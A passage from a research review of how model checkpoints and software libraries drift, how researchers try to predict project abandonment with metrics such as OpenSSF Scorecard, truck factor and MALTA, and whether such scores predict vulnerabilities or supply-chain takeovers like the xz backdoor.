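However, the study compared the timing of changes without checking whether the same change reached both sites. Suppose a developer fixes a tokenizer fault on GitHub on 1 May, and someone edits an unrelated tokenizer setting on the hub on 17 May. This would look like a 16-day delay, even though the fix never reached the hub. If no change on the hub ever follows a fix, there is no delay to include in an average. The 15.82-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a user should expect to wait for a correction.

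The 39.4% is also not the share of families with missing corrections, because much of the work on GitHub has no reason to reach the hub. Tidier training code, for example, doesn't alter a model until someone trains it again. The latest hub change to IndoBART, an Indonesian language model, was an update to its system prompt in June 2022. The latest GitHub change came almost 18 months later, in December 2023, but it was to a benchmark version, and nothing suggests that it belonged in the hub copy.

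The paper's best example of corrections not reaching the hub is another Indonesian model, bert-base-indonesian-522M. Its hub repository opened on 23 June 2020 and had no activity until 22 September. During July and August, the developers updated the model's description on GitHub, corrected model names, changed the base model in the code and added a training script. When they resumed work on the hub, they copied over only a few of the updates, mainly essential configuration files and converted weights, so some of the information there stayed outdated or incomplete. It is unclear whether the missing updates would have changed the model's output.

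Corrections made on the hub can also fail to reach a model's GitHub repository. The owners of Magicoder, a model for writing code, used the hub to change its chat template, the fixed text that a program puts around a user's message so that the model can recognise it. The latest change in Magicoder's GitHub repository only updated a citation. If the GitHub instructions still contain an old template, people who copy it may get worse answers than those who use the one on the hub.

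The study covered only models with at least 10,000 downloads. Less popular models probably get less attention on both sites, so their owners may more often fail to copy corrections from one site to the other.

### Measured effects on results

No one seems to have published measurements of a program's results before and after an unannounced change to a checkpoint, a template or a library default. The closest measurements compare named model versions, or different settings within one version of a library.

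*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested hosted language models as essay graders and compared an older version of a model with a newer one in five cases. The researchers had predicted that an update would change how strictly a model graded but not how well it agreed with the reference scores. Strictness changed in all five comparisons, and agreement changed in four.

The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement by between 0.025 and 0.059, and moving on to Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by more, between 0.090 and 0.128. Users could see these changes of model because each version has its own name. But a program that requests a moving name, which the provider can point to a newer version, could go through the same rise and fall without any change to its code. The comparison can't separate the effect of new weights from the effect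 of changes in the provider's software.

During the study, the provider restricted access to Sonnet 4 for accounts like the researchers'. The researchers detected this within hours because they were regularly sending the model the same test questions, with random variation turned down. Losing access is easier to notice than slightly different answers, so the episode is only weak evidence that such a test would catch subtle drift.

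*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest measurement for library defaults. The researchers used lm_eval, a program for testing language models, to give a small Qwen model 1,000 school mathematics problems. The program offers a strict and a flexible rule for finding the final answer in the model's text. The strict rule rejected 617 responses because the model often put a dollar sign in front of the number. The researchers' own method counted 336 of those responses as correct.

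Changing the rule raised the reported accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's text was identical. Whenever a user applied a chat template, the program also automatically turned on another setting that moved each worked example out of the question and into a separate turn of the conversation.

The researchers had fixed the program at version 0.4.12, which included both rules, so none of this came from changes in the software over time. But if a new release made the other rule the default, this model's scores could change by 33 percentage points from one release to the next. Someone who compared an old score with a new one would probably conclude that the model had improved.

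### Models that projects seldom replace

Developers rarely revisit a model once their program uses it, so they have few chances to notice drift. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared consecutive releases of active GitHub projects. Developers added, removed or replaced a model between only 406 of 2,814 pairs of releases (14.4%), while they changed a software library between 38.1% of them.

The gap exists partly because the researchers could not see every model change. Version updates made up 39% of the library changes, but models had no comparable category. Only 86 of the 539 models in the projects (16%) had any version information in their names, and few projects specified a revision. If an owner replaces the weights behind a name, the project's code stays the same and the study misses the change, so the 14.4% measures only how often developers chose to change their models.

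Projects also tend to accumulate models. Among the development lines that changed their models, 39.2% ended with more than they started with and 10.6% ended with fewer. The typical growing line doubled its number of models, giving developers twice as many to check.

When developers do change a model, their own users may not hear about it, so those users can experience drift even if the developers know exactly what changed. The researchers found written mention of 38% of the model changes, compared with 67% in a sample of library changes. Most of these mentions were in commit messages and other notes for fellow developers, and only 17% were in release notes.

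Some developers do change models in response to changes in other software. Of the 328 model changes with a stated reason, 13 were due to incompatibility with other software. In another case, a project removed ConvNeXt, an older image model, after it ran into performance problems with a newer version of transformers.

### When the owner has gone

An abandoned checkpoint gets no new weights unless someone takes over its name, so a user who wants the same answers next year may be better off with it than with a model whose owner improves it every month. This holds only if the user also keeps the surrounding software the same.

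Otherwise, the checkpoint may need adapting. An active owner can make a small repair, such as the new setting for mo-di-diffusion, for everyone at once. Without an owner, each user would have had to find the problem and add the setting to their own program.

Owners also leave few records of the software their models need. In the sample of 50,000 models, Castaño and colleagues found only 466 commits that added a dependency, for example by uploading a list of required packages. Many models need only a standard library such as transformers, but the library's version can still affect their results. Once the owner has left, there may be nobody to ask which version produced the scores on the model's page.

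Whether corrections reach users depends on which part of a project the team has abandoned. If the team stays active on GitHub but stops using its model hub account, most downloaders won't see its corrections. If the whole team leaves, corrections stop, but users can still discover faults. A user who notices that a nut classifier is wrong about coconut can post a warning on the model's discussion page, but a program that loads the classifier by name never displays that page. The classifier also becomes less accurate as recipes change and its training data goes out of date.

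An abandoned library's defaults stop changing, unlike an active library's. This limits drift in much the same way as pinning the library's version, but it also leaves any security flaws unfixed.

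## Predicting which projects will be abandoned

If users knew which dependencies would lose their maintainers in the next year, they could replace those dependencies before anything broke. Researchers and toolmakers have tried to predict this from public records of commits, releases and replies. Most of their measures describe a project's recent activity, so they are useful for predicting abandonment only when that activity declines gradually.

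### Recent commits and replies

The best-known measure of recent activity belongs to OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from a branch of the Linux Foundation that rates source repositories on security practices. Its "Maintained" check gives each repository a score from 0 to 10, based on the previous 90 days. Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard*, set out the formula:

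score = 10 × (commits + issue activity) ÷ (90 ÷ 7)

Issue activity means issues and comments from the project's owners, members and collaborators. The divisor is the number of weeks in 90 days, about 12.9, so an average of one action a week gives the maximum score of 10. Anything above 10 counts as 10, and the result is rounded to a whole number. Archived repositories and those less than 90 days old get 0.

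Suppose the owner of a recipe library made five commits and answered two issues in the last 90 days. The formula gives 10 × 7 ÷ 12.9 = 5.4, so the score is 5. If the owner had instead made 13 commits in one afternoon and done nothing on the other 89 days, the score would be 10, because only the total matters. The formula also counts commits by bots the same as commits by people.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. According to Scorecard's description of the check, some small utilities need no upkeep, such as a library that determines whether a number is even. About 34% of monthly scores were 0 in Tsakpinis and colleagues' sample, the 1% of PyPI packages most central to the dependency network. Nesbitt classed only 8.1% of heavily used PyPI repositories as dead. The samples differ, but many projects that score 0 probably have an owner who would answer if asked. Scorecard's README suggests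 that some users may prefer to check only whether a repository is archived.

### The truck factor

The truck factor is the number of developers who would have to leave before a project was in serious trouble. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes a widely used way to estimate it. A program first identifies which developers know each file well enough to count as its experts. It then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, and repeats this until more than half of the files have no expert left. The estimate is the number of developers removed.

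Suppose a project has 20 files, and each has one expert: Ana for nine files, Ben for seven and Chloe for four. If Ana leaves, nine files (45%) have no expert. If Ben leaves too, 16 files (80%) have none, so the truck factor is 2.

*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) uses the commit history to identify the experts on each file. It gives the most weight to creating the file and less to later changes. This is only a rough guide to what people know. For example, a developer who commits code written by an AI model gets credit for it, whether or not they understand it.

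A low truck factor shows how much damage a departure could do, but it doesn't predict when anyone will leave. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) and found that 315 (16%) had lost all the developers counted in their truck factor. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because new core developers took over.

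Developers who leave a project may come back. *Myth* (2024) cites an earlier study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped contributing for at least a year. The chance of returning was between 35% and 55%.

Truck factor is of little use for predicting which checkpoints will be abandoned. The median model on Hugging Face has one author, so most models would have a truck factor of 1 whether or not their owners still maintain them.

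### Release intervals and version lag

Another approach is to compare the time since a project's last release with its usual pace:

release ratio = days since the last release ÷ average days between releases

*Identifying unmaintained open source packages at scale*, by Infield, a company that sells dependency management tools, compares the time since a package's last release with its usual interval between releases. If a package usually has a release every month but has had none for a year, the ratio is about 12, and the package may be abandoned. If it usually has one release a year, the same gap gives a ratio of 1, and there is less reason to worry. Infield combines this ratio with the absolute time since the last release. Zhong and colleagues used a similar method for PyPI but gave recent gaps more weight. Neither method is very informative for a package with only one release, because it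 has no usual interval.

Version lag describes the user's copy of a library, not the project itself. In an example from Panter and Eisty's *MALTA*, the newest version of a library is 2.3.0, but one Linux distribution supplies 2.0.0 and another supplies 2.1.0, so their lags are 0.3.0 and 0.2.0.

Version lag fails as a measure when a project stops publishing releases. Suppose a project published version 1.4 in 2019 and its owner then disappeared. Someone who still uses 1.4 has the latest version, so their lag is zero and will still be zero in 2030. Someone three releases behind on an active project has a larger lag, but can get the latest fixes by updating.

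### How long machine learning tools last

A survival model estimates the chance that a project will last to a given age. Its main difficulty is that some projects are still active when the study ends, so nobody knows how long they will eventually last. Leaving them out would make lifetimes look too short. The Kaplan-Meier method counts each project for as long as researchers could observe it. Each time a project stops, the method multiplies the estimated chance of survival by this fraction:

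1 − (projects that stopped ÷ projects still under observation)

For example, suppose researchers follow ten projects and two stop at the age of one year. The estimated share of projects that stay active past that age is 8/10, or 80%. Two of the remaining eight are only 18 months old and still active when the study ends, so they drop out of the count. Three of the last six then stop at the age of two years, which halves the estimate to 40%.

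In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) applied this method to programs that test how well models cope with altered or hostile inputs. They found 28 such tools on GitHub, most of them from universities. On 21 January 2026, five were active, one was archived, and 22 were inactive, meaning they had no commits in the past 180 days. The inactive tools included CleverHans, which has more than 6,400 stars.

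Among the 27 tools that were not archived, the estimated chance of remaining active was 92% after one year and 30% after five, and the median time to inactivity was 3.39 years. Another passage in the paper gives 85.7%, 25.5% and 2.89 years instead. The medians differ by half a year, so inactivity probably starts at the last commit in the second set of figures and 180 days later in the first. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned Than One Might Think* (2025) also uses the date of the last commit. Comparing lifetimes across studies therefore requires checking which date each study uses.

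These figures are the closest thing to an abandonment rate for machine learning packages, but they come from a small group of research tools and a strict rule for counting a tool as inactive. Six of the 22 inactive tools had commits during 2025, and some of those may well resume. A survival curve also describes a whole group, so a user can't tell from it which tools will be among the 30%.

### How MALTA scores a project

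Panter and Eisty designed MALTA to correct version lag's blind spot. It gives each project a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means stronger evidence of maintenance. It compares an 18-month evaluation period with the 24 months before it and combines three parts:

| Part | Weight | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Development activity | 55% | (recent commit rate ÷ earlier commit rate, at most 1) × e^(−days since last commit ÷ 180) |
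| Responsiveness | 35% | share of patches decided × (1 − decision time) × (1 − age of open patches) |
| Metadata | 10% | average of scores for stars, forks, watchers and a low number of open issues, multiplied by 0.3 if the repository is archived |

The decision time and the age of open patches are medians, expressed as fractions of 180 days and capped at 1. Commits that only change documentation don't count as activity.

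Suppose a project had 48 commits in its first 24 months and 18 in the next 18 months, with the last commit 90 days before the end of that period. Its commit rate has halved, and the 90 days without a commit multiply that ratio by 0.61, so its activity score is 0.30. The project received ten patches in the evaluation period. Its maintainers decided on six, in a median of 36 days, and the other four have been open for a median of 90 days. Its responsiveness score is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. If its metadata score is 0.50, its total score is 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.30.

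MALTA counts any score below 0.40 as high risk and labels scores from 0.20 to 0.39 "probable abandonment". The example project would get this label even though it averages a commit a month and someone accepts or rejects most of its patches within weeks.

Finished packages score even lower. If nobody submits a patch, MALTA leaves out responsiveness and rescales the other two weights. A package with no submitted patches, no recent commits and a metadata score of 0.50 then gets 0.10 × 0.50 ÷ 0.65 = 0.08, which falls in the "effective abandonment" band. This rescaling applies to the 44.3% of packages in the study that received no patches during the evaluation period.

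### What MALTA found in Debian

The study covered 11,047 packages from the Linux distribution Debian whose source code is on GitHub. Version lag rated 9,918 of them as low risk, but MALTA rated 6,167 of those (62.2%) as high risk.

Under MALTA, 57.7% of all 11,047 packages were at high risk, so a low version lag was of almost no use for judging whether a project was active. A high version lag was, if anything, a good sign, since only 17.7% of the 249 packages with the largest lags were at high risk. This is because a copy of a package can fall far behind only if somebody keeps publishing new versions.

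The 6,167 packages had gone an average of 2,019 days without a commit, but this figure is unreliable because most of it comes from an assigned value. The researchers found no commits before the evaluation date for 3,056 packages in the full dataset, and they assigned each of these 3,652 days, or ten years. More than 2,600 of the 6,167 packages have that value, and they account for at least three-quarters of the average. If all 3,056 were in this group, the remaining packages would average only about 415 days. The median, 1,067 days, also depends on how many packages received the assigned value.

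Panter and Eisty first tested whether MALTA's scores could separate active packages from declining ones. They took the labels from an earlier tool of theirs that sorts packages by changes in their version numbers. They report the result as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen active package scores higher than a randomly chosen declining one, so guessing would give 0.5. MALTA's AUC was 0.783, but its activity part alone got 0.803, so the other two parts made it slightly worse at this task.

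They also checked whether MALTA could identify the 628 packages with archived repositories. The full score had an AUC of 0.944, but this test is circular because the score includes a penalty for being archived. Without the penalty, the AUC fell to 0.686, and activity alone again did better, with 0.743. Even these results may be too high, since an archived repository can't receive commits. Some of the inactivity that MALTA detected was therefore a result of archiving rather than an early sign of it.

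With the penalty removed, MALTA rated 90.9% of archived repositories as high risk, but also 55.3% of the others. Only about 9% of the packages it rated as high risk were archived. Panter and Eisty point out that some of the apparent false alarms are probably correct, because many owners never archive their abandoned projects. Others are probably finished packages, and the study can't distinguish them from abandoned ones.

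The 62.2% is therefore good evidence that version lag misses inactive projects, but a poor estimate of how many Debian packages are abandoned. MALTA also describes a project's condition at a single point in time, and the study did not test whether a low score predicts what happens to the project afterwards.

### Whether releases slow down first

If projects usually slowed down before they stopped, users could predict abandonment from longer gaps between releases. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* tested whether projects slow down first, using 403,048 Java libraries created between September 2014 and September 2023. It counted a library as abandoned if it had no release in the two years before the data ended in September 2024. By this rule, 206,768 libraries (51%) were abandoned. About a quarter of the libraries created from 2015 to 2021 had their last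 release within a year of their first.

The researchers took libraries with at least four releases and divided the time between each library's first and last releases into quarters. They labelled a quarter "fast" if its average gap between releases was at least 20% shorter than the library's overall average, and "slow" if it was at least 20% longer. The most common pattern among abandoned libraries was a fast quarter, a slow one, and then two with no releases except the final one. This pattern occurred in 5.7% of abandoned libraries and 2.8% of active ones.

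Four of the ten most common patterns among abandoned libraries showed a slowdown. Together they covered 7.8% of all abandoned libraries, or about 14% of those with enough releases to have a pattern. Many other libraries had less common patterns, so the true share that slowed down is probably higher.

Active libraries slow down too. Four of their ten most common release patterns went from fast to slow or to no releases, and these four covered about 13% of active libraries. One of them, a fast quarter followed by a normal one and two slow ones, was twice as common among active libraries as among abandoned ones. A slowdown therefore does little to distinguish a project about to be abandoned from one that has matured.

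Some libraries also stopped without slowing down. Over their lifetimes, 43,928 abandoned libraries (21.3%) averaged more than two releases a month, compared with 17.5% of active ones. Another 3.9% of abandoned libraries went through a period of few or no releases, then had a burst of releases just before they stopped.

These patterns would also be hard to apply, because the quarters of a library's life depend on the date of its final release. Until users know that date, they can't tell whether a quiet spell falls in the second quarter or the last.

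### Two models that try to look ahead

Tsakpinis and colleagues tried to forecast Scorecard's "Maintained" score one to six months ahead. They reconstructed the scores of 3,220 repositories behind central PyPI packages from 2021 to 2023, leaving out those that always scored 0 or always scored 10. They trained two kinds of model on three to twelve months of past activity.

The models predicted the exact score about 77% to 78% of the time. When the researchers grouped the scores into low (0 to 2), moderate (3 to 7) and high (8 to 10), accuracy rose to about 95%. Always guessing the most common group would have been right 46.5% of the time.

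That is a weak comparison, because a project's score rarely changes much in a month. If 95 of 100 projects stay in the same group, a rule that always predicts no change is right 95% of the time. The researchers mentioned this kind of baseline but did not test it. Users mainly need to know when a project's level of activity will change, and the models were less impressive at that. They predicted whether a score would rise, fall or stay stable with 80% to 83% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for always choosing the most common answer.

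The tests also used later months of the same repositories, so they don't measure how well the models would work on projects outside the training data. The models forecast a score, which can drop to zero because a package is finished rather than abandoned.

Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Abandonment of Open Source Software Projects with An Integrated Feature Framework*, built a model that predicts abandonment itself. They collected 115,466 GitHub repositories with at least 32 stars. Half had been archived or had a clear statement that work had stopped. Keyword matches were as misleading as in Coelho and Valente's search. Of the 1,174 matches that the researchers checked by hand, only 404 meant that the project was abandoned. They therefore used two language models to read the rest and resolved the models' disagreements themselves.

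The prediction model estimates how long each project will last. Xu and colleagues trained it on 80% of the repositories and tested it on the other 20%. They measured its accuracy with the C-index, the share of project pairs that a model puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and their model scored 0.846. A version that used only simple counts, such as stars and commits, scored 0.748. Adding information about who used each project, giving more weight to people involved in other well-regarded projects, raised this to 0.826.

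The C-index measures how well a model ranks projects, not how much warning a user would get. A model that correctly predicts that one project will stop before another may still be wrong about both dates by years. Because the split was random, the test projects came from the same years as the training projects. A stricter test would train the model on data up to, say, 2022 and check its predictions for 2023 and 2024.

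Half of the repositories in this dataset were abandoned, but the share will be much lower among most users' dependencies. Suppose five of a program's 100 dependencies will be abandoned in the next year. If a model catches four of them but also flags one in five of the others, the developer gets 23 warnings, and 19 of them are false.

### Predicting inactivity from inactivity

A model can look accurate because its input already contains the answer, a problem called label leakage. Suppose researchers call a project abandoned if it has no commits during 2025, and they give a model each project's commits through September 2025. Those commits cover nine of the twelve months that determine the label. The model can rule out every project with a commit in those nine months and classify most of the others as abandoned. It would be right most of the time, but it would have learned little more than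 the researchers' definition.

In the survey of robustness tools, active tools had a median of 144 commits in the previous two years, and inactive ones had a median of zero. Owotogbe and colleagues don't present this as a prediction, but because they used recent commits to define the two groups, a model given those commit counts could separate them almost perfectly.

The Scorecard forecasts have a milder form of the problem. A score one month ahead covers 90 days, and the model already has the data for about 60 of them. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because Tsakpinis and colleagues found that accuracy hardly fell at longer horizons, where there is no overlap. The more likely explanation is that most projects keep the same level of activity for months.

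Xu and colleagues avoided the most direct form of leakage by using owners' notices instead of inactivity as the label. But one of their model's three most influential inputs was the time since a maintainer was last active. Owners often post a notice long after they stop working, so the model may partly be detecting projects that have already stopped. Counts that cover a project's whole life, such as total commits, can also leak information because they partly indicate how long the project lasted.

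To avoid these problems, researchers can choose a cut-off date, give the model only data from before that date, and define abandonment only by what happens afterwards. They can then compare the model with a simple rule, such as flagging every project that has been quiet for six months.

### How early a warning can come

None of these studies establishes a reliable warning time. Panter and Eisty cite a survey of archived projects that found about two years of active development, followed by more than a year of decline before archiving. A user of such a project could have a year's notice, but much of it would come after most of the work had stopped, and anyone who looked at the commit history could see the decline without a model.

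Abandonment is harder to predict when the cause is sudden, because commits, releases and replies can look normal beforehand. A maintainer may lose a job or fall ill, or a company may cancel a project that its staff were updating every week. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how many projects are abandoned this way.

Sometimes a project is abandoned because of events outside it. Electronic WeChat was a popular unofficial program for using the Chinese messaging service WeChat on a Mac. Its developers abandoned it after Tencent, WeChat's owner, released version 2.0 of its own Mac program in August 2016. Xu and colleagues found that maintainers became less active and influential users gradually left before the project formally ended, while its star count stayed high. But users could not have learned of Tencent's plans from the repository.

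Even less information is available for predicting which checkpoints will be abandoned. All of these studies use packages or source repositories, and no similar predictive model seems to exist for model hubs. Most checkpoints get a few commits on the day of upload and none afterwards, so they have no steady activity whose decline could serve as a warning.

Users can at least identify the projects that a sudden departure would badly affect. A library that depends on one employee of one company has a truck factor of 1 from the start, but its Scorecard rating can stay at 10 until that person is laid off.

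## Whether maintenance scores predict security failures

A developer who avoids packages with low maintenance scores presumably expects fewer security problems. These problems include large numbers of reported vulnerabilities, slow fixes, and takeovers of packages by strangers. Researchers have compared scores with vulnerability counts and, less directly, with fix times, with mixed results. No published study seems to have tested whether maintenance scores predict takeovers, and there are good reasons to expect that they would predict them poorly.

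### Reported vulnerabilities

In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) found that packages with higher Scorecard ratings had more reported vulnerabilities, the opposite of what they expected. They used Scorecard's overall score, a weighted average of its checks, including "Maintained", and counted the known vulnerabilities of 2,422 packages (1,833 from npm and 589 from PyPI) in two public databases. Each extra point on the ten-point scale was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, a sizeable difference given that the average across nearly all the packages was about two. But the score explained only 4% of the variation, so it is almost no help in predicting how many vulnerabilities any one package has.

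Closer scrutiny of popular packages could produce this result. Suppose two packages each contain 20 flaws, and security researchers find ten in the one with millions of users but only one in the other, which has few users. The popular package then has ten times as many reported vulnerabilities, although its code is no worse. It probably also has enough maintainers to review changes and answer issues, which raises its score.

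Zahan and colleagues suggested this explanation. The packages they studied averaged 427 direct dependents and 72 million downloads a year, which gave many people a reason to look for flaws. They couldn't confirm the explanation because their model did not account for popularity. They also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so the study doesn't show whether high-scoring packages are more likely to have none.

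A larger study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), examined 146,951 npm packages and found that those with higher scores had fewer vulnerabilities. It allowed for each project's age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies. The paper reports 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point, but this type of model uses a logarithmic scale, so the coefficient of −1.4 should mean that the expected number falls by about 75% per point.

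The two results are compatible because the studies counted different things. The 2022 study counted every vulnerability ever reported in the package itself. The 2025 study counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, but included those in the project's dependencies. Ten fixed vulnerabilities in a package would count as ten in the older study and zero in the newer one. A well-run project could easily have more reported vulnerabilities than a poorly run one but fewer open ones.

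Part of the 2025 result is probably circular. The number of open vulnerabilities came from one of Scorecard's own checks, which loses a point for each open vulnerability and counts towards the overall score. The paper doesn't describe removing this check from the overall score. Going from zero to ten open vulnerabilities lowers the overall score by about 1.3 points if nothing else changes, based on Scorecard's published weights for the ten checks that applied to nearly every repository in the study. A drop of that size is large when 90% of the packages scored 3.6 or less.

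Zahan and Williams also tested some checks separately, which avoids this problem. Projects with high "Maintained" scores had fewer open vulnerabilities than otherwise similar projects with low scores. This is the most direct evidence that maintenance and security are correlated, though it comes from a single snapshot and can't show which came first. Projects that reviewed code before merging it had more open vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams attribute this to reviewers finding more of them.

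Advisory counts can also combine accidental vulnerabilities and malicious code, which are very different problems. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, collected 31,267 vulnerability reports from two databases. On npm, 48.6% of the reports concerned malicious code, compared with 13.9% on PyPI.

### Time until a fix

Published fix times range from weeks to years, largely because researchers measure from different starting points. Rabbi, Champa and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Clock*, measured from the release of a flawed version of a Java library. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) measured from the date a vulnerability became public, and *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) measured from the earliest public report of a flaw in an MCP server, a program that lets AI models use outside tools. Zahan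 and Williams measured how long packages kept using a flawed dependency after its fix came out.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbi and colleagues | First release with the flaw | First release without it | 1,433 days on average for critical flaws |
| *Original Sin of npm* | Publication of the vulnerability | Release of a fix | About 83% had a fix before publication |
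| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | Earliest public report | Commit with the fix | 37.3 days on average, where there was a fix |
| Zahan and Williams | Release of a dependency's fix | Package starts using it | 1,085 days on average |

Rabbi and colleagues come closest to testing whether active projects fix their own flaws faster. Among 1,411 libraries with known vulnerabilities, those with more frequent releases had shorter fix times, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Libraries with more dependents were slightly slower to fix flaws (correlation 0.13). The paper's conclusion describes popular libraries as faster, which contradicts its own figures.

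These times include the years before anyone knew about a flaw. If a developer introduces a flaw in 2018 and someone discovers it in 2023, a fix within a week of discovery still counts as taking five years. A library that publishes weekly also reaches its next release sooner than one that publishes yearly. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if active maintainers responded no faster to reports.

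Measuring from publication creates a different problem, since most npm maintainers have a fix ready by then. The roughly 7% of vulnerabilities with no fix are more relevant to abandonment, but maintainers are still working on fixes for some of them. Fixes may be slower for Python packages. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an earlier study of 1,396 PyPI vulnerability reports, in which 41% of the vulnerabilities were fixed only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months.

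In the MCP study, maintainers failed to respond in only three of 53 cases, but in nine others they responded and did not fix the flaw. A score that rewards replies would rate those nine projects as healthy.

Zahan and Williams got conflicting results on whether high-scoring packages replace flawed dependencies sooner. In a regression, high-scoring packages appeared slightly faster. But when similar projects were compared, those scoring above the median took about 75 days longer than those below it. High scores tended to go with faster replacement in large, newer projects with many contributors, and with slower replacement in small, older ones. Only 15% of the packages had usable data.

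Akhavani and colleagues found that vulnerabilities also lasted much longer before being fixed in 2024 than in 2017, though the paper gives the increase as 85% in one place and 95% in another. If a study compares an active project's recent vulnerabilities with a quiet project's old ones, this trend could look like an effect of maintenance.

Abandonment can still be harmful despite these results, because a package with nobody left to publish a release won't get a fix. A score that reliably identified abandonment would therefore predict the worst delays. Activity scores mostly measure how busy a project is, not whether anyone would respond to a serious report.

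### Takeovers of healthy projects

An activity score can rise while an attacker prepares a takeover. The person who put a backdoor in xz first spent more than two years helping with the project. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of those contributions are still in the source code. Regular commits raise a "Maintained" score, and a second active developer can improve the truck factor from 1 to 2.

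xz did score poorly on other Scorecard checks. *What can we learn about the backdooring of xz* (jvt.me, 2024) reports the results of running the tool on the evening the backdoor became public. The project scored 0 for code review, because 29 of 30 recent changes had no review, and 0 for protecting its main branch. These scores are very common, which makes them a weak warning. In Zahan and Williams's sample, 75% of packages scored 0 for code review and 86% for branch protection, so a developer who rejected every such package would have few left to choose from.

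Scoring people instead of projects has similar limits. *ARMS* (2025) proposes a reputation system for contributors and applies it to the xz attacker, whose account was less than a year old when they joined the project. The system would have found little evidence in their favour and recommended extra checks. That might have helped, but many honest newcomers also have short histories. The paper acknowledges that reputation can't catch attacks like the 2018 compromise of ESLint, a tool for checking JavaScript code, where the attacker broke into a real maintainer's account.

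Attackers can use stolen accounts and publishing tokens just as well against active projects as against abandoned ones. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks of this kind from 2018 to 2026. The targets included ultralytics (a package for image-recognition models), LiteLLM (in its first compromise of 2026) and axios (a widely used JavaScript package for web requests). On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios from its lead maintainer's account.

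An attacker who uploads directly to a registry leaves no trace in the source repository beforehand, so an activity score has nothing to detect. The score also changes too slowly. The malicious releases in the 12 attacks stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, while OpenSSF runs its public scan once a week and the "Maintained" check covers the previous 90 days.

The closest thing to a test of whether these scores predict attacks covers malicious packages of every kind, not just takeovers. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) evaluated SourceRank on 48,666 packages that had appeared in PyPI's feeds of new uploads in late 2024. SourceRank, from the package index Libraries.io, adds up 18 measures such as recent releases, contributors and stars. The 210 malicious packages averaged 3.46 points and the others 7.75, but the two groups' scores overlapped a lot.

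The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged packages that are malicious with the share of malicious packages that get flagged. A perfect detector scores 100%. SourceRank's best result on the PyPI packages was 14.87%, although it had reached 94.5% on an older collection of malware. The difference arose because SourceRank deducts five points once a package is recorded as removed from its registry, so in the older collection it was largely identifying malware that others had already caught.

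### A worked example with one hijack in 10,000

Even a much better score would produce mostly false alarms, because takeovers are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a registry has a million packages and attackers hijack 100 of them in a year. A score that flags 80% of those 100 in advance, but also 10% of the rest, would flag 80 packages correctly and 99,990 wrongly.

| Invented example | Hijacked | Not hijacked | Total |
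|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 99,990 | 100,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 899,910 | 899,930 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 80 of the 100,070 flagged packages are hijacked, or about 1 in 1,250. A team that replaced every flagged dependency would make more than a thousand replacements for each hijack it avoided. For half of the flagged packages to be hijacked, the score could wrongly flag only 80 of the 999,900 packages that are not, or 0.008%.

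The invented rate is realistic for npm. Santos-Grueiro counted 1,654 npm packages that attackers compromised between April 2023 and September 2026. That is about 470 a year, or a little over 1 in 10,000 of npm's roughly 4.2 million packages. The rate should be higher among established packages, because the count included only packages with at least three earlier versions, and much of npm consists of packages that hardly anyone has developed or used. The rate also varies a lot from year to year. The 1,654 packages came from only 33 incidents, some of which spread through many packages within days.

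The assumed 10% false-alarm rate is optimistically low. A rule that treated a "Maintained" score of 0 as the warning would flag most of PyPI, since 75.9% of packages scored 0 in a study that Tsakpinis and colleagues cite.

### Faked stars, downloads and commits

Popularity is an even less reliable sign of safety, because people can buy or fake it. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) built a tool to detect fake stars, described in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*. One repository the tool flagged appeared to contain a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake. The only visible warning was a GitHub issue, apparently opened by a victim.

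There seems to be no comparable large-scale count of faked downloads. The best evidence from a model hub is still the downloads and likes of the repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which were almost certainly inflated.

Commit histories can be misleading too. Zahan and colleagues cite a 2022 warning from the security company Checkmarx that people can falsify a commit's date and author. This can make a repository look older than it is, or make well-known developers appear to work on it.

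Montaruli and colleagues found that 15 of the malicious PyPI packages (7%) listed an unrelated, legitimate repository as their own. Libraries.io did not check these claims, so it credited the packages with the stars and contributors of the repositories they listed. These packages averaged 10 points, well above the average for ordinary packages. A user who compares a package with its listed repository may notice the mismatch, but the total score does not show it.

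### Uses for an imperfect score

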